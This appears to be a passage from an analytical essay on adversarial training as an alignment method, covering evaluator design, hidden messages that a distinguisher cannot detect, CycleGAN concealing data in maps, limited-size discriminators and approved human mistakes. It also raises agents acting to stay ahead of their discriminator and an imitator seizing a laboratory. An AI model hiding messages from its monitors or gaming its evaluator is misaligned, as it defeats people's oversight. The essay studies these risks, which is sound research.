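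Experiments in 2025 and 2026 mostly tested whether adversarial training beats supervised fine-tuning. That claim is easier to support than the premise that people want whatever survives adversarial training. In *GLARE*, adversarial training did beat supervised fine-tuning, but evaluators still usually preferred the real continuation of a meeting to the generated one.

### When the dream is a good letter

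Ordinary adversarial training does not constrain the scores of outputs that neither people nor the model produce. Contrastive dreaming addresses this gap, but it assumes that the highest-scoring output is bad, which becomes less true as the evaluator improves.

Suppose 80% of the negatives come from the model and 20% are dreams with distribution $d$, and there are as many approved examples as negatives. The best evaluator is then

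$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + 0.8\,q(y) + 0.2\,d(y)}$$

If the model matches the approved distribution and the dreams so far have all been nonsense, every approved reply scores $1/1.8$, or 0.56, and every dream scores zero, as intended. But the next search for the highest score will find an approved reply. It might find the supervisor's favourite, the refund with a replacement, which makes up 20% of the approved file. If the dreams are all that reply, training lowers its score to 0.36 because its high score led the search to it.

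A person could check each generated sample before it is used as a negative, but the scheme is meant to avoid depending on human oversight. Mao and colleagues' image experiment used high-scoring generated pictures as negatives, which is a milder version of the same idea. It worked well, but the generated pictures came from an ordinary image generator, and the reference pictures were better on the whole. The experiment doesn't show what would happen after many rounds of unrestricted search.

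### Keeping the evaluator ahead

Another commenter objected to ranking agents and evaluators on one scale. There could be a strong evaluator that only one agent can game, and a very weak evaluator whose only rule is to reject any agent with that agent's source code. Almost any other agent could game the weak evaluator, but the one that games the strong evaluator could not. Bricman agreed that the single scale was probably his most fragile assumption, but he doubted that training would produce such a weak evaluator.

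The same commenter asked whether the scheme only replaces the problem of aligning one system with that of aligning two. Bricman replied that it splits the problem into an easier part and a harder one. The easier part is training an agent on the evaluator's score, which developers know how to do because the evaluator runs on a computer. The harder part is getting the evaluator to match what people want, for which he relied on the fixed set of approved examples and the growing supply of negative ones.

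Recent experiments support several of his practical suggestions. Models exploited frozen discriminators, and refitting the discriminators prevented this in PARED and in Chi and colleagues' chat experiment. Training RARO's critic without older outputs hurt performance more than removing any other component, which supports training against past opponents. A larger discriminator made one of Chi and colleagues' students worse, which is consistent with the idea that an evaluator can be too far ahead of the model it trains.

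VARL's result on the number task is evidence against the point of no return, at least for present models. The model briefly found a way to cheat that the discriminator missed, but it did nothing to preserve that advantage. Bricman was worried about an agent that understands its training and acts to stay ahead of the discriminator, and none of these experiments included such an agent.

### Imitators and distinguishers

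*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an older article on the AI alignment website Arbital, covers the case where the only aim is to imitate a person. An "imitator" (the generator) answers questions, and a "distinguisher" (the discriminator) tries to tell its answers from a person's.

In one example from the article where this works well, people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given. A distinguisher can check whether a grid is correct even if it can't solve the puzzle, so it catches an imitator that can't solve Sudoku. Whenever an efficient program can imitate the person, an imitator can get a good score by doing so.

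In the second example, the person answers with photographs of cat drawings. The imitator's photographs look the same but contain hidden messages. If the distinguisher can't detect the messages, it can't penalise them. *A possible training procedure for human imitators*, a companion post, traces the problem to how easily the imitator can change its output in some important way without the distinguisher detecting it. The imitator needs only one such change, while the distinguisher has to be able to detect all of them.

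Something similar happened in practice with CycleGAN, a system that turns aerial photographs into maps and back. The newsletter Import AI (2017) reported a finding that CycleGAN hid information about the photograph inside the map, which let it reconstruct details that an ordinary map leaves out.

CycleGAN hid information because another part of its training rewarded accurate reconstruction. Plain imitation gives a model no comparable reason to hide information. But many later methods add a second goal, such as writing code that passes tests, and training will favour anything that helps with that goal and that the discriminator doesn't detect. A feature map that reduces a story to a short summary leaves out many details that a model could use in this way.

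A commenter on the companion post suggested letting the discriminator see the generator's internal state, but noted that a person's answer comes without any such record, so the discriminator could identify generated answers just by checking whether one was attached. Bricman's idea of letting the evaluator inspect the agent would need a way around this.

Still, a discriminator may be useful without catching everything. In a related discussion, one participant argued that an imitation of someone who accepts correction should accept it too. If the imitator tried to take over a laboratory by force, even a modest discriminator could tell that the person wouldn't have done that. The participant granted that subtler ways of taking control would need a further argument. Someone replied that the argument assumes an idealised discriminator, which nobody should expect to have in time.

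### Compared with likelihood training

Arbital compares the distinguisher with what it calls retrodiction, which scores the imitator by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. This is maximum likelihood, and it has no hidden-message problem. Suppose an imitator is perfect except that a share $\rho$ of its pictures contain messages, which the person's never do. It has only $1-\rho$ of its probability left for ordinary pictures, so its average loss rises by

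$$-\log(1-\rho)$$

The penalty is 0.69 if half the imitator's pictures contain messages and 2.3 if nine tenths do. It applies even if nobody can detect the messages, because the calculation uses the imitator's probabilities, not its pictures. SPACE's loss offers some of the same protection, since it penalises a model for giving an approved reply a lower probability.

One weakness of likelihood is that its loss doesn't show how bad a model is in absolute terms, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. An average loss of 200 per letter could mean that the model is poor or that the clerks are unpredictable, whereas an error in a Sudoku grid is easy to identify.

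The other weakness is computational. Suppose a person thinks of two 500-digit prime numbers, writes down their product, and then writes down the primes. A program can easily imitate this by choosing the primes first, but a model that predicts the text from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

*A possible training procedure for human imitators* proposes a partial remedy. The model first generates some hidden data $a$, here the two primes, and a fixed function $f$ turns them into the text $y$. During training, a second model $g$ looks at the finished text and proposes hidden data that could have produced it. This gives a lower bound on the text's probability:

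$$\log p_\theta(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim g(\cdot \mid y)}\big[\log p_\theta(a) - \log g(a \mid y)\big]$$

In this example, $g$ can read the primes off the end of the text. In general, finding suitable hidden data may be hard, and according to the post, the method might still need more computation than training against a distinguisher.

### Discriminators of limited size

Besides missing hidden messages, a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect that the generator's outputs lack most of the target's variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that training can therefore appear to succeed while the generator's distribution is still far from the target.

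Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the discriminators that a network with $k$ parameters can represent, with scores between 0 and 1. A simple measure of how well they can separate two distributions is

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(p,q) = \max_{D \in \mathcal{F}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_p[D] - \mathbb{E}_q[D]\,\big|$$

Suppose we draw $N$ replies from the approved distribution $p$, and the generator $q$ only repeats those $N$ at random. For any one discriminator chosen in advance, the probability that its averages on $p$ and $q$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. The number of noticeably different discriminators grows exponentially with $k$. If $N$ is somewhat larger than $k/\varepsilon^2$, the sum of these probabilities over all of them is still small, so probably no discriminator in $\mathcal{F}$ can separate $p$ from $q$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The survey *Generative Adversarial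 Networks (GANs)* (2018) states the result in this form, leaving out logarithmic factors.

More approved examples don't solve the problem, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a small distance can mean either that the generator is close to the target or that the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference. It also gives a theorem that a large enough generator can fool every discriminator of a given size by using part of its random input to choose among a limited number of simpler generators.

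How much this matters depends on the discriminator. *GLARE*'s discriminator has three billion parameters, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives about 300 billion replies, more than any shop needs. But a large network may not use all its capacity, so the formula can't guarantee that the discriminator would detect a repetitive generator.

PARED's discriminator is far smaller and can detect only differences in the averages of 44 numbers computed from each reply. By Carathéodory's theorem, some set of at most 45 replies, in the right proportions, has exactly the same averages as the whole approved distribution. In principle, a model could therefore answer the teapot letter using only those replies, and this discriminator would detect no difference from the approved distribution.

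*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) offers a way to measure missing variety without a discriminator. It relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. If a generator can make $N$ equally likely pictures, a sample of about $\sqrt{N}$ has a good chance of containing a duplicate. A program picks out the most similar pairs in a sample, and a person checks whether each pair is effectively the same picture.

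According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), Arora and Zhang tested two GANs trained on photographs of celebrities. At least half the time, a batch of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate, which suggests that the GANs could produce about $400^2$, or 160,000, different faces. This estimate is too low if a generator makes a few pictures very often, but that also shows a lack of variety. Those GANs are old, so their results are weak evidence about current models, but the shop could run the same test on 400 replies to the teapot letter.

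### Mistakes that people approve

Even a discriminator of unlimited size can only compare the model's outputs with what people approved, including any mistakes they approved. Suppose the clerks often cite a consumer law that doesn't exist, and the supervisor has never checked. The citation appears in 30% of approved letters and 10% of the model's. If the two sets of letters don't otherwise differ, a letter with the false citation scores 0.75 and one without it scores 0.44. Training will therefore make the model cite the law more often.

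Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If the supervisor occasionally approves a bad letter because she is tired, the faults will vary from letter to letter, and no single fault will become a reliable sign of approval. But the discriminator can't distinguish a mistake she makes consistently from a preference. More rounds of training won't remove the mistake, and a better discriminator will reproduce it more accurately.

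In proposing oversight leagues, Bricman assumes that people can't judge a capable agent well enough to oversee it, yet his evaluator gets its standard from examples that people supplied or endorsed. That may work if people can recognise good behaviour in simple cases and the evaluator extends their judgement correctly to harder ones. But we can't use the approved examples to check whether it does, because nobody was able to judge the harder cases.
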